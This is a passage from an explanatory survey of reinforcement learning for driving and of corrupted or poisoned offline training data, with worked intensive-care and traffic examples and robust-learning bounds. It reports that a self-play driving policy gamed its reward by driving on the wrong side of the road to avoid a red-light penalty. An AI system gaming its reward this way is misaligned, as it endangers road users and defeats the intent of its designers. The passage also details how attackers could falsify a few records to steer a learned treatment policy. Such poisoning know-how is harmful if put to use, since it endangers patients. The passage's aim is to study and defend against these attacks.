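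Offline learning does not solve the problem that crashes are rare. Careful drivers produce logs with few crashes, so a program that learns from those logs has little evidence about how crashes happen or how to avoid them. Pooling logs from many cars helps somewhat. But if rarity is the main concern, a simulator is better because researchers can stage a dangerous situation as often as they like.

### Learning among copies of itself

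In self-play, a program practises against copies of itself, as programs do in chess and Go. In Gigaflow, up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, all controlled by the same neural network. Each gets a random destination and its own mixture of rewards, such as for reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. As a result, some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. None of them can see another's goals or reward settings, so the network has to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

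Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy without human driving data. They tested it on three benchmarks, two of which use recordings of real traffic, and it beat the best previous program on each. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged the policy at fault in five. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or because the scenario began with a collision already under way.

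The researchers also report more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in long simulated drives, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. This comparison is much less convincing because every other road user in those drives was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training.

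Still, the benchmark results are the best evidence against the idea that trial and error is so dangerous that a program must learn from records. This program learned entirely by trial and error, and no one was hurt.

The result has been hard to repeat. Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the system. On a standard set of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, their two policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. But their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had 630 and 57 years of driving experience, compared with 9,500, so the low scores do not refute the Gigaflow results.

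### What simulators leave out

One of the Tartu policies learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights by driving on the wrong side of the road. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane and deducted points for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the car sometimes drove round it. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined. Unlike a traffic law, a reward has to cover every such case explicitly.

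The policy did not learn to give way properly either. In 63 staged encounters at junctions and roundabouts, no cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59 percent of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for 39 percent of the pedestrians waiting to cross. Since every car in training used the same policy, the cars could settle on any convention that avoided crashes, including one that people do not follow. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

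A small amount of human driving data can reduce collisions in simulation. The 2026 study *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* compared self-play with and without such data. With 100 training maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the collision rate among rule-following simulated cars from 34.6 to 22.4 percent, while adding three hours cut it only to 25.5 percent. With 10,000 maps and no human driving, the rate was 9.0 percent, so variety in the simulated world mattered more than the human examples.

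Simulators can also misrepresent how people and vehicles move. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars, and trains each kind of road user with its own equations. In early versions of the Tartu simulator, cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage. The researchers added a limit on grip and randomly varied how strongly each car responded to its controls. Without that variation, their policies made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA. Since a policy can fail when moved from one simulator to another, it may also fail on a real road.

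The largest gap is in perception. The Tartu policy received the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles. A real car must estimate these from sensors that make errors and cannot see through a parked van. Gigaflow hid some objects and added some noise, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say a working system would need a much more accurate model of sensing. They also say their results do not yet show how well such policies drive in the physical world.

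### Offline learning in driving today

Driving logs record real people and real sensor errors, so they are useful alongside simulators. But in 2025 and 2026, offline reinforcement learning for driving was still mostly a research subject, and some of its datasets came from simulators.

Noguchi and Yamamoto trained a policy that drives from camera images alone. They built the dataset by having several existing policies drive in a simulator that generates realistic images from real recordings. They added random errors to some of these policies' planned paths, and one policy chose its actions at random. This gave the learner examples of collisions and of cars leaving the route, which logs of good driving would mostly lack. A second term in the training objective pulled the policy towards paths based on what human drivers had done nearby, to keep it from copying the bad driving. The trained policy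 crashed less and completed more of its routes than policies trained by imitation. Although the policy learned offline, its dataset depended on exploration that would have been unacceptable in traffic.

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) uses logs to study a coverage problem particular to traffic. Suppose that in the logs of one kind of merge, 60 percent of drivers waited and 40 percent pulled ahead. The other car sped up in 50 percent of the cases where the driver waited, but in only 2 percent of those where the driver pulled ahead. Both actions are common, so ordinary pessimism would allow either. But the driver waited while the other car sped up in 30 percent of the records, and pulled ahead while it sped up in only 0.8 percent, a 37.5-fold difference. Of this, a factor of 1.5 comes from the driver's action (60 against 40 percent) and a factor of 25 from the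 other car's behaviour (50 against 2 percent). The researchers estimate the second factor separately and penalise the policy when that factor is too large.

They compared this method with imitation and with plain offline reinforcement learning, using the same network type and training data. The tests, scored out of 100, came from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The other vehicles responded to the car in only some of the tests.

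| Test set | Other vehicles respond? | Imitation | Plain offline learning | With the interaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| General | Yes | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Hard | No | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Hard | Yes | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Random | No | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Random | Yes | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

Plain offline learning beat imitation in four of the six tests, but by less than 2 points each time, and scores often varied by a point or more between checkpoints of the same training run. This fits the earlier expectation that offline learning has only a small advantage when the recorded drivers are competent. The interaction penalty helped most when other vehicles could respond. *CoIRL-AD* (2025), which combined imitation with reinforcement learning on recorded data, also found that reinforcement learning was particularly useful in difficult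 and under-represented scenes. However, its main test compared only the next three seconds of the planned path with a recording.

Selim and colleagues also tested their policy in a full-size truck, which followed and interacted with other vehicles on a snow-covered test track. This is closer to real use than a benchmark, but they give only examples of the truck's driving and no rate of failures or takeovers. Two of the three researchers work for the truck maker TRATON, so the method has commercial interest there, as it does at Toyota, but neither study describes a product in service.

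It is harder to establish which learning methods companies use in the cars they deploy. Waymo's safety figures cover its cars' performance but not the method used to train them. Rosa Del Mar (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that Waymo considers imitation insufficient for rare situations and argues for further training in a realistic simulator, including by reinforcement learning. If that is accurate, Waymo favours simulated trial and error over purely offline learning. Wayve, the company behind the 2018 experiment, went on to use recorded driving. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, fewer than 40 hours of data from employees' drives around Cambridge were enough for its model to drive around the block.

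Trial and error can fairly be called infeasible if the program may try any action among people who have not agreed to take part. It is feasible in a simulator, or for a slow car with a safety driver on a closed road. It is probably also feasible for a trained car that varies its behaviour within tested limits, for example by leaving a gap of two or three seconds to the car ahead. Danger alone therefore does not make it necessary to learn driving from records. The better argument for using records is that they show how real people and real sensors behave, which is true only if the records are accurate.

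## What counts as corruption of a dataset

A dataset is corrupt when the records the learner receives differ from those the true environment would have produced. The cause can be an attacker or a clerk who mistypes a dose. To prove or test anything about corruption, researchers also have to specify how much of it there is. They have three main measures, which can give very different results for the same dataset: the share of records changed, the total size of the distortion, or a limit on the size of each change.

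### How each part of a record can be false

Any of the four parts of a transition can be false. The examples below use the steroid patient and the car behind the lorry.

| False part | Intensive care | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| State (s) | The chart gives a systolic blood pressure of 135, but it was 105 | The log puts the lorry 60 m ahead, but it was 30 m ahead |
| Action (a) | The chart shows 200 mg of hydrocortisone, but the nurse gave none | The log shows gentle braking, but the driver did not brake |
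| Reward (r) | The file lists a dead patient as a survivor, giving +1 instead of −1 | The log omits a collision, giving +0.1 instead of −10 |
| Next state (s′) | The day 3 entry holds another patient's normal results | The log shows a gap of 29 m half a second later, but it was 26 m |

A false reward or next state makes the learner misestimate the value of an action that someone really took. A false action distorts the estimates for both the recorded action and the real one. If the chart shows steroids for a patient who received none, the learner attributes the outcome to steroids and loses a record of a patient treated without them. A false state links the outcome to the wrong kind of patient or traffic situation.

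One false entry in a patient's chart can corrupt two transitions. The chart stores the blood pressure for day 3 once, but that number is both the next state in the day 2 transition and the state in the day 3 transition. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) altered the two copies of a state independently in experiments on simulated robots. This is simple to program, but falsifying a chart entry would change both copies in the same way.

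### Replacing some of the records

In ε-contamination, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues define it, an adversary inspects N honestly collected transitions and replaces up to εN of them with any transitions it chooses. With 10,000 transitions and ε = 0.01, the adversary can replace up to 100. The learner receives all 10,000 with no indication of which ones were replaced. The false rewards can be any number, so one record could show a reward of a million.

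Whether the adversary can choose which records to replace also matters. In an older model, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the records are picked at random. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses a version in which every reward has the same fixed probability of coming from the adversary. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 records concern a rarely used drug. If 1 percent of all the records are replaced at random, about one of those 100 will be false, but an adversary who can choose the records can falsify all 100.

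The value of ε also depends on what counts as one record. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count either transitions or trajectories. A trajectory is the series of all transitions from one patient's stay or one drive. If every patient's stay consists of seven daily transitions, altering one transition for 10 percent of the patients corrupts 10 percent of the trajectories but only 1.4 percent of the transitions. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses a third kind of record, made up of two trajectories and a person's judgment of which is better. It requires ε to be below one half, so that true records outnumber false ones.

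### Distorting the data during collection

Ye and colleagues assume that the adversary acts earlier, while the data is being collected. At each step the person collecting the data chooses an action, and the adversary changes the reward and the next state before that person sees them. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure is 105 but a tampered monitor shows 80, so the doctor raises the dose of norepinephrine. Later entries in the chart may be accurate, but they describe events that would not have happened without the false reading. Editing the archive a year later would not have changed the patient's treatment.

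Counting changed records makes little sense here, because nobody can say which later entries would have been the same without the attack. Ye and colleagues therefore measure how far each record would mislead the Bellman calculation of an action's value. Let T be that calculation with the true environment, Tᵢ the same calculation with the environment that the corrupted record i reflects, and g a function that gives a value to every possible next state. The record's corruption and the cumulative corruption are:

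ζᵢ = | (Tg)(s, a) − (Tᵢg)(s, a) |

ζ = ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζ_N

Rewards are scaled so that no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total. Suppose that braking behind the lorry really earns an immediate reward of 0.01 and leads to situations worth 0.60 on average, for a total of 0.61. If the corrupted log has the same reward but situations worth only 0.40, the total falls to 0.41, and the record adds the difference of 0.20 to ζ.

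On this scale, a changed record can add at most about 1 to ζ, so ζ is at most about εN, the number of changed records. Ye and colleagues therefore describe ε-contamination as a special case of their model, but this is not quite right because the adversary in ε-contamination can also falsify states and actions. For example, a forged record of a treatment that nobody gave adds nothing to ζ if its outcome is one the treatment would really have produced.

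Yang and colleagues widen the measure to cover this. They compare how often each action appears in the data for a given state with how often the doctors or drivers really took it there. The largest ratio between the two, in either direction, is ζᵢ′, and the total becomes:

ζ = sum over all records of (2ζᵢ + log ζᵢ′)

Suppose doctors gave steroids to 20 percent of patients in some state, but the altered data show 40 percent. The largest ratio is then 2, so each record in that state adds log 2, or about 0.69. Yang and colleagues also take the largest Bellman gap over all possible value functions. With a single value function g, a record that put the car in the wrong lane would add nothing to ζ whenever g gave both lanes the same value.

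### Changes small enough to escape notice

A falsifier who expects somebody to look at the data has to avoid absurd values. Researchers represent this with bounded perturbation, in which no value may move by more than a set amount, usually a multiple b of its standard deviation across the dataset:

| false value − true value | ≤ b × standard deviation

If blood glucose has a standard deviation of 50 and b is 0.1, a reading of 150 can become anything from 145 to 155. The definition allows changes to every record in the file.

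Limiting the size of changes to a dataset does not guarantee that they will go unnoticed. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres in half a second. If a log shows it covering 9 metres, both positions may look normal, but they do not fit the recorded speed. Many small changes can also shift the statistics of the whole dataset. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore tests its attack against software that looks for anomalous records, which is more informative than a size limit alone.

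*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) replaces the limit on each record with a cap on the sum of the squared changes over the whole dataset. The attack makes the largest changes to records with a large temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value a record implies, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), and the learner's estimate, Q(s, a). A record with an error of 2 gets a change four times as large as one with an error of 0.5. Most of the data change very little, and the paper reports that common statistical defences miss the attack.

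Bounded perturbation does not suit outcomes with only two values. A patient either survived or died, so a false entry always switches the reward between −1 and +1. Someone limited to small changes would have to alter measurements such as blood pressure instead. In robot experiments, changes to rewards are often large too. Yang and colleagues' standard setting replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because offline learners tended to withstand small random changes.

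### Two large changes or a hundred small ones

An invented dataset shows how far the three measures can differ. It holds 100 patient-days, each with a recovery score from 0 to 1. Ten patients received steroids and averaged 0.50, and 90 did not and averaged 0.55, so the correct conclusion is to withhold steroids. For simplicity, each patient's state and treatment fully determine the score, and later days do not matter. In one version of the dataset, somebody changes the scores of two steroid patients from 0.05 to 0.95. In the other, a faulty conversion adds 0.01 to every score.

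| | Two scores raised by 0.9 | All scores raised by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records changed (ε) | 2% | 100% |
| Cumulative corruption (ζ) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Within a limit of 0.02 per record? | No | Yes |
| Average with steroids | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Average without steroids | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Treatment that looks better | Steroids | No steroids |

The file with 100 small changes is 50 times as corrupt as the other when measured by ε, but the file with two large changes is almost twice as corrupt when measured by ζ. Only the file with two large changes leads to the wrong treatment. Even so, ζ does not reliably measure damage, because it does not depend on which treatment the errors favour. Adding 0.02 to each of the 90 scores without steroids would also give a ζ of 1.8, but would only make the correct treatment look better.

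Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence from a simulated walking robot. They varied the share of records changed and the size of each change, but kept the product of the two at about 0.005. Ye and colleagues multiply this kind of product by the number of records to get a rough estimate of ζ in their own experiments, so ζ was about the same throughout. Conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic method used in the steroid study, scored 3,718 on clean data. One attack applied the same size limit to every record it targeted. When it changed 1 percent of the records by up to 0.5, the score fell to 929. When it changed 10 percent by up to 0.05, the score fell to 2,987. The attack with the smaller ε did far more damage, and this difference could not have been predicted from ζ.

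The difference was smaller for implicit Q-learning, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that seem to have worked well. It scored 1,779 on clean data, 1,291 after the few large changes and 1,715 after the many small ones. The harm done by a given amount of corruption therefore also depends on the learning method.

### Random and adversarial corruption

In experiments, random corruption adds noise to records picked by chance, while adversarial corruption makes changes chosen to do harm. For their random tests, Yang and colleagues picked 30 percent of the transitions and moved each value by up to one standard deviation. For the adversarial tests, they trained a program on clean data, then used its value estimates to search, within the size limit, for the false state in which the recorded action would look worst. They corrupted rewards by reversing the sign, which in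 a hospital dataset would score deaths as survivals.

Even the adversarial tests corrupted randomly chosen records. This makes the attacker much weaker than the adversary in ε-contamination, who could target the records of a single drug. Qiu and colleagues measured the effects of choosing harmful changes and of choosing which records to change, again with conservative Q-learning and 1 percent of records changed by up to 0.5. Random noise lowered the score from 3,718 to 3,152. Harmful changes to randomly chosen records lowered it to 2,129, and harmful changes to records with large temporal-difference errors lowered it to 929. On this task, targeting records with large errors reduced the score about as much as replacing random noise with harmful changes.

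Corruption labelled adversarial is not always worse than random corruption. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, applied both kinds to 30 percent of the data for three simulated robots. Implicit Q-learning averaged 34.5 points under random corruption and 22.5 under adversarial corruption. A version that Yang and colleagues designed to resist corruption averaged 34.0 under random and 38.2 under adversarial. The scores vary a lot and come from only three runs each, but another plausible reason for the reversal is that the attacker had optimised the changes against a different program, and the changes that most harm one learner may do less harm to another.

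"Random" and "adversarial" describe the pattern of the errors, not anyone's motive. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, point out that people who prepare training data for robots may add wrong trajectories by accident or on purpose. A clerk who always enters one drug's doses in the wrong unit could do more harm than someone who deliberately changes numbers at random.

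### Problems that resemble corruption

Ordinary sensor noise is part of the environment and does not count as corruption. A blood-pressure cuff may read 103 or 107 when the true value is 105, and the learned policy will receive the same kind of readings when it is in use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues include random noise in the rewards of their clean dataset. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) treats human judgments the same way. Its clean labels are already partly random, and a label is corrupted only when an adversary flips it. A cuff that read 10 points too high until a technician repaired it did corrupt the data, though accidentally, because its errors did not cancel out and the policy will receive correct readings.

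An unrecorded confounder, such as the antibiotics missing from the vasopressin data, can mislead a learner even if every entry is true, so a misleading dataset is not necessarily corrupt. A reward is corrupt when the stored number differs from what the researchers' rule gives. The vasopressin study's reward could score a death as highly as a recovery, but it was badly chosen rather than corrupt, because the stored numbers followed the rule.

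Records can also go out of date. Some of the patients in the vasopressin study were treated in 2012, and an accurate record of their care may be a poor guide to treatment today. The Bellman gap does not distinguish outdated records from tampering, because if T describes a present-day hospital, every outdated record adds to ζ. The learned policy may also change the environment, for example if drivers discover that automated cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) treat such reactions and an adversary's changes to the training data as separate problems that a learner may face together.

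A sticker that makes a finished driving system misread a stop sign is a test-time attack. It also corrupts a dataset, but only if the car stores the misreading and engineers train the next version on it.

### False records and manipulated events

An attacker can also influence a dataset by manipulating events instead of altering the records of them. A suspicious record may therefore be false, or it may accurately describe an event that someone manipulated. Comparing each entry in the record with what actually happened shows which is the case. If any entry is wrong, the record is false, whatever caused the error.

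Suppose 1,000 drivers pass through a junction where 100 would normally turn left and 900 would go straight. Somebody hacks the navigation system and sends another 300 drivers left. The cars record all 1,000 transitions correctly, but the data misrepresent how people normally drive. The data also contain 600 records of going straight instead of 900, so the learner has less evidence about the road ahead. A program that copies the drivers would turn left 40 percent of the time instead of 10. An offline reinforcement learner could still work out that turning left is slower, as long as the reward reflects the real delay and the state includes everything else that affects the delay.

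The same detour produces false records if the log misstates it. The reward is false if it uses the travel time that the hacked navigation system gave, and the state is false if it includes the entry "main road closed" when the road was open. An entry that reads "navigation reports main road closed" would be true, so applying the test requires knowing exactly what each entry is supposed to describe. If somebody tampers with a hospital pump so that it delivers ten times the prescribed dose, a chart of doses given is true if it records the delivered dose and false if it records the prescribed one, even though nobody touched the chart.

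The formal definitions work poorly for manipulated events. In the correctly logged detour, ε is zero because nobody replaced a record, and ζ, as Ye and colleagues define it, is also zero because turning left still leads to the same place. Yet Ye and colleagues give hacked navigation instructions as an example of the threat they study. They offer an algorithm for cases where the shift in states and actions is known, but leave the general problem open. Yang and colleagues use a wider measure that captures the detour. Left turns are four times as common as they should be, so each record at the junction adds log 4, or about 1.39. But the measure would have the same value if somebody had forged the extra left turns.

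The Bellman gap has the opposite fault when an attacker changes the consequences of actions. A tampered monitor that shows a blood pressure of 80 and a poisoned drip that really lowers it to 80 can produce the same gap, but only the monitor produces a false record. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies attacks like the poisoned drip, which change the environment's real rewards and transitions. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) compares this to changing the distribution from which the data come. An auditor could expose the tampered monitor by checking the chart against another instrument, but would find the poisoned patient's records accurate.

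An attacker who manipulates events must act before data collection ends. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an attacker can mislead an online learner into collecting only records of poor decisions, whereas an offline learner's dataset is already fixed. But before collection ends, while people are still driving or treating patients, an attacker can influence what they do and therefore what the records cover.

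Deleting records can corrupt a dataset even if every remaining record is true and nobody manipulated the recorded events. If 25 of 100 patients survived on treatment A, deleting 67 of the 75 deaths would leave 25 survivors among 33 patients, so the treatment would appear to save about three patients in four instead of one. Liu and colleagues count additions and deletions as corruption, as well as alterations. The definition of ε-contamination keeps the number of records fixed, so it can represent a deletion only as a replacement. An auditor who checked the 33 remaining records against the original charts would find no errors, and would discover the deletions only by comparing the file with a separate list of everyone who received the treatment.

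## Why changing a few records can change the policy

The number of false records needed to change a policy depends on which records are falsified. Suppose a hospital dataset has 10,000 records. Treatment A was given to 4,000 patients, and 60 percent of them survived. Treatment B was given to only 40, and 50 percent of them survived. The remaining patients received treatments with lower survival rates. A learner that compares survival rates correctly selects A. Changing five of the deaths under B to survivals raises B's survival rate to 25 out of 40, or 62.5 percent, and the learner selects B instead. Only 0.05 percent of the records are false, but for every 1,000 patients who then receive B instead of A, 100 more die.

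Attacking A's records would be much harder. An attacker would have to relabel more than 400 survivals as deaths to push A's recorded survival rate below B's true 50 percent.

Pessimism makes the attack on B harder but does not prevent it. Suppose the learner subtracts a penalty of 1/√n from each survival rate, where n is the number of patients who received the treatment. The penalty is 0.016 for A and 0.158 for B, so B now needs 30 survivors to score higher than A, which takes ten changes instead of five. If the file stores outcomes as numbers and nobody checks their range, a single change is enough to mislead the learner that compares plain averages, because replacing one 0 with a 5 raises B's average as much as five false survivals.

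### The pigeonhole argument

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If an adversary can replace a share ε of the records, no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times

d × H × ε

The loss is the best policy's total reward minus the learned policy's. H is the number of decisions in an episode, such as a hospital stay, and each decision earns an average reward between 0 and 1. In the model, rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d features that describe each combination of state and action. For a learner that keeps a table, d is the number of these combinations.

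For a table, the argument runs as follows:

1. The N records cover d combinations, so at least one combination has no more than N/d records.
2. The adversary can change εN records and spends all of them on that combination. The false share there can reach εN ÷ (N/d) = dε.
3. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can raise the combination's average reward by dε.
4. Suppose the average reward of another action lies halfway between the rare action's true and false averages. The rare action is really worse by dε/2 but looks better by dε/2.
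5. An honest hospital in which the rare action really is better by dε/2 could have produced the same file. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, and whichever action it picks, it loses dε/2 in one of them.
6. If the program faces this choice at each of H steps, it loses H × dε/2.

Treatment B makes up 1/250 of the file, the same share as one entry in an evenly filled table of 250 combinations. Changing 0.05 percent of the file can falsify up to 250 × 0.05 = 12.5 percent of B's records, which matches the rise from 50 to 62.5 percent.

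In the formal proof, the adversary hides a good action by changing all its recorded successes to failures. It changes only rewards, and it needs to know only how often each combination tends to appear, not what the individual records contain. Balancing the dataset does not remove the problem, because step 1 holds however the records are distributed, and the rarest combination is even rarer in an uneven dataset.

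More data does not help either if the adversary can change a fixed fraction of the records, because N cancels out in step 2. A file twice as large has twice as many records of treatment B, but the adversary can also change twice as many. More data does help if the adversary can change only a fixed number of records, since ε then falls as the file grows. Ordinary confidence intervals account for chance but not for false records. This limitation applies to *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), in which a program trained on 335,703 transitions judged 69.9 percent of the clinicians' actions to be suboptimal with 99 percent confidence.

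Once d reaches 1/ε, which is 100 combinations when 1 percent of the records are false, the adversary can falsify every record of the rarest combination. The unavoidable loss is then of the same order as H, the most that any policy could earn, so no useful guarantee is possible. Good robust methods for estimating one average or fitting one predictor have errors that do not grow with the number of variables. But a reinforcement learner has to estimate d averages from one file, and the adversary can concentrate the false records on any one of them.

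### A worst case in intensive care

Medical models easily exceed this limit. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients into a simulated environment for testing algorithms. The environment has 716 states and 25 actions, or 17,900 state-action combinations, so the guarantee no longer holds once 0.0056 percent of the records are false.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports an average stay of 14.42 four-hour steps for the AI Clinician, which used a very similar table. At that rate, 17,000 patients supply about 245,000 transitions, and at least one combination in the table has no more than 13. Someone who changed those records could give that entry any value.

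This is a worst case. The proof uses an artificial problem in which the program can go straight to the corrupted state and stay there, whereas patients in a real hospital reach a state because of their illness. If all 716 states were equally common, at most about 2 percent of patients would pass through any given one. Survival is the only reward in these models, so a reward recorded mid-stay would be an obvious forgery. The adversary would instead have to falsify the patient's next state and keep it consistent with the rest of the chart.

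Developers also exclude actions that are rare in a given state. The AI Clinician's developers required an action to occur at least about five times, and Choudhary and colleagues raised that minimum to about 20. This removes the easiest targets, but an adversary who can forge whole records can also push a rare action over the threshold.

Komorowski and colleagues report, as evidence of safety, that in 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 percent of the time. In the other 237 states, doctors had chosen it 5 percent of the time or less. The figures above imply about 330 records per state, and 5 percent of that is about 16 records. So in nearly a third of the states, the recommendation may depend on so few records that one person could alter them by hand.

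### What a robust learner can guarantee

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also designed an algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration, that comes fairly close to the limit. It randomly divides the records into H groups, one for each decision in an episode. It then works backwards from the last decision, using the Bellman equation to fit a formula for Q(s, a) to one group at each step.

The algorithm uses robust regression, which limits the influence of records with absurd rewards. In an ordinary least-squares fit, one such record can distort the whole formula. No regression method can detect the five false survivals under treatment B, because survival is a normal entry, but a robust method keeps the damage roughly proportional to the share of false records.

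If the data cover every combination, the loss is at most a constant times

(a noise term that shrinks as 1/√N) + (σ + H) × H² × ε/ξ

Here σ measures the random noise in the rewards and ξ measures coverage. In a table, ξ is the share of records in the rarest combination. If treatment B is the rarest, ε/ξ is 0.0005/0.004, or 0.125, the same 12.5 percentage points as before. In an evenly filled table, ξ is 1/d and the second term becomes roughly H³dε. This matches the limit in d and ε but not in H, so for ten decisions the guarantee is about 100 times weaker than the limit allows.

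Hospital data rarely cover every combination of patient state and treatment, because doctors avoid treatments they consider harmful. With partial coverage, the algorithm needs a penalty that accounts for false records as well as chance. When the algorithm keeps a table with one entry per combination, this penalty is roughly H × √(ε/share), where H is the number of decisions in a course of treatment, ε is the fraction of records that are false, and "share" is the fraction of records that contain the combination. The upper bound on the loss then grows with √ε instead of ε, which is much worse when ε is small.

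The example shows how cautious this is. Suppose the learner allows for ten false records, so ε is 0.001. Without constants and the allowance for chance, the penalty is 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B. The learner would reject B even if all 40 of its patients had survived. Ten false outcomes can raise B's average by at most 0.25, so B's penalty is twice as large as it needs to be.

### Why the learner has to know ε

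With full coverage, the algorithm uses no penalty and does not need a value for ε, the level of corruption. With partial coverage, the penalty depends on ε. If ε is set too low, a few false records can lead to a bad policy, and if it is set too high, the algorithm rejects good treatments.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that a better algorithm cannot avoid this, because a clean file and a falsified one can be identical. The loss can be large. Suppose 1 percent of patients received a rare treatment and all of them survived, while half of those on the usual treatment survived. If ε is 1 percent, the patients on the rare treatment may all have died. A learner that treats the records as accurate would then choose the rare treatment and lower survival from 50 percent to zero. This can happen even when the data cover the best policy very well, since the better treatment here accounts for 99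 percent of the records.

An audit could estimate ε, but random checks are a poor way to find a few false records. An auditor would have to check about 4,500 of 10,000 records at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of five false ones. Checking the 40 records of treatment B would find all five. Knowing which records a recommendation depends on is therefore more useful than estimating the error rate of the whole file.

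### Giving unusual records less weight

Ye and colleagues found a less wasteful way to allow for corruption. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the learner's margin of error grows with √ζ, where ζ is the cumulative corruption. They divide each record's squared error by a weight:

weight = max(1, uncertainty/α)

A record's uncertainty is high when few other records resemble it. More precisely, it measures how much the outputs of two formulas can differ on that record when they are close across the dataset as a whole. In a table, it is about 1/√n for a combination with n records. The setting α is inversely proportional to the amount of corruption the learner should withstand. Giving a record less weight also raises its uncertainty, so the algorithm recalculates the weights until none changes by more than a factor of two.

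Suppose the learner allows for ten false outcomes (ζ = 10), and α is 0.1. The records of treatment A keep a weight of 1. If the calculation continues until the weights settle, those of treatment B reach a weight of 2.5, so B's 40 records count as 40/2.5, or 16. B's uncertainty rises from 1/√40, or 0.158, to 1/√16, or 0.25. Leaving out constants, the penalty is also 0.25, which is the most that ten false outcomes can add to the average of B's 40 records (10/40).

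In a table, the weights change only the penalty. All 40 records of B receive the same weight, so their average stays the same. When different combinations share features, the weights also stop unusual records from pulling the fitted formula towards them.

| Learner | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Survivors among B's 40 patients needed to prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares plain averages | 0 | 0 | 25 |
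| Subtracts 1/√n | 0.016 | 0.158 | 30 |
| Uses uncertainty weights, with ζ = 10 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 34 |
| Uses the robust penalty of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, with ε = 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Impossible |

Since 20 patients actually survived, an adversary must change 14 records to fool the learner that uses uncertainty weights. But that learner would also reject B if B really did save 80 percent of patients.

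In linear models, the loss due to corruption falls from about d × √(ζ/N) to d × ζ/N, where N now counts trajectories and the total reward is at most 1. With 10 features, 10,000 trajectories and ζ = 25, it falls from 0.5 to 0.025. Ye and colleagues adapt the pigeonhole argument to show that no algorithm can do better than a constant times d × ζ/N, even if it knows ζ.

This comparison overstates the improvement, because the new figure assumes a dataset that covers every feature well, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues had already obtained a loss proportional to ε under that condition. The theory also requires ζ to be known. Ye and colleagues tuned α in their experiments instead, and they leave the case of unknown corruption open.

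Lowering d also reduces the loss. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which only s of the d features matter, though the learner does not know which. With partial coverage, its guarantee depends on √s instead of √d. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the guaranteed loss is about a tenth as large, and the guarantee holds even with fewer records than features. However, the version with the best guarantee takes too long to compute for large problems, and the faster version has a weaker guarantee. This approach does not help with a table, because each entry is a separate feature and all of them matter.

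### Finding the cheapest attack

The pigeonhole argument shows that a harmful attack exists in some problem. For a particular dataset, an attacker can calculate the best one. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treat this as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a target policy and looks for the smallest change in the rewards that makes the learner adopt it:

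minimise the size of (false rewards − true rewards)

so that Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, any other action) + m in every state s

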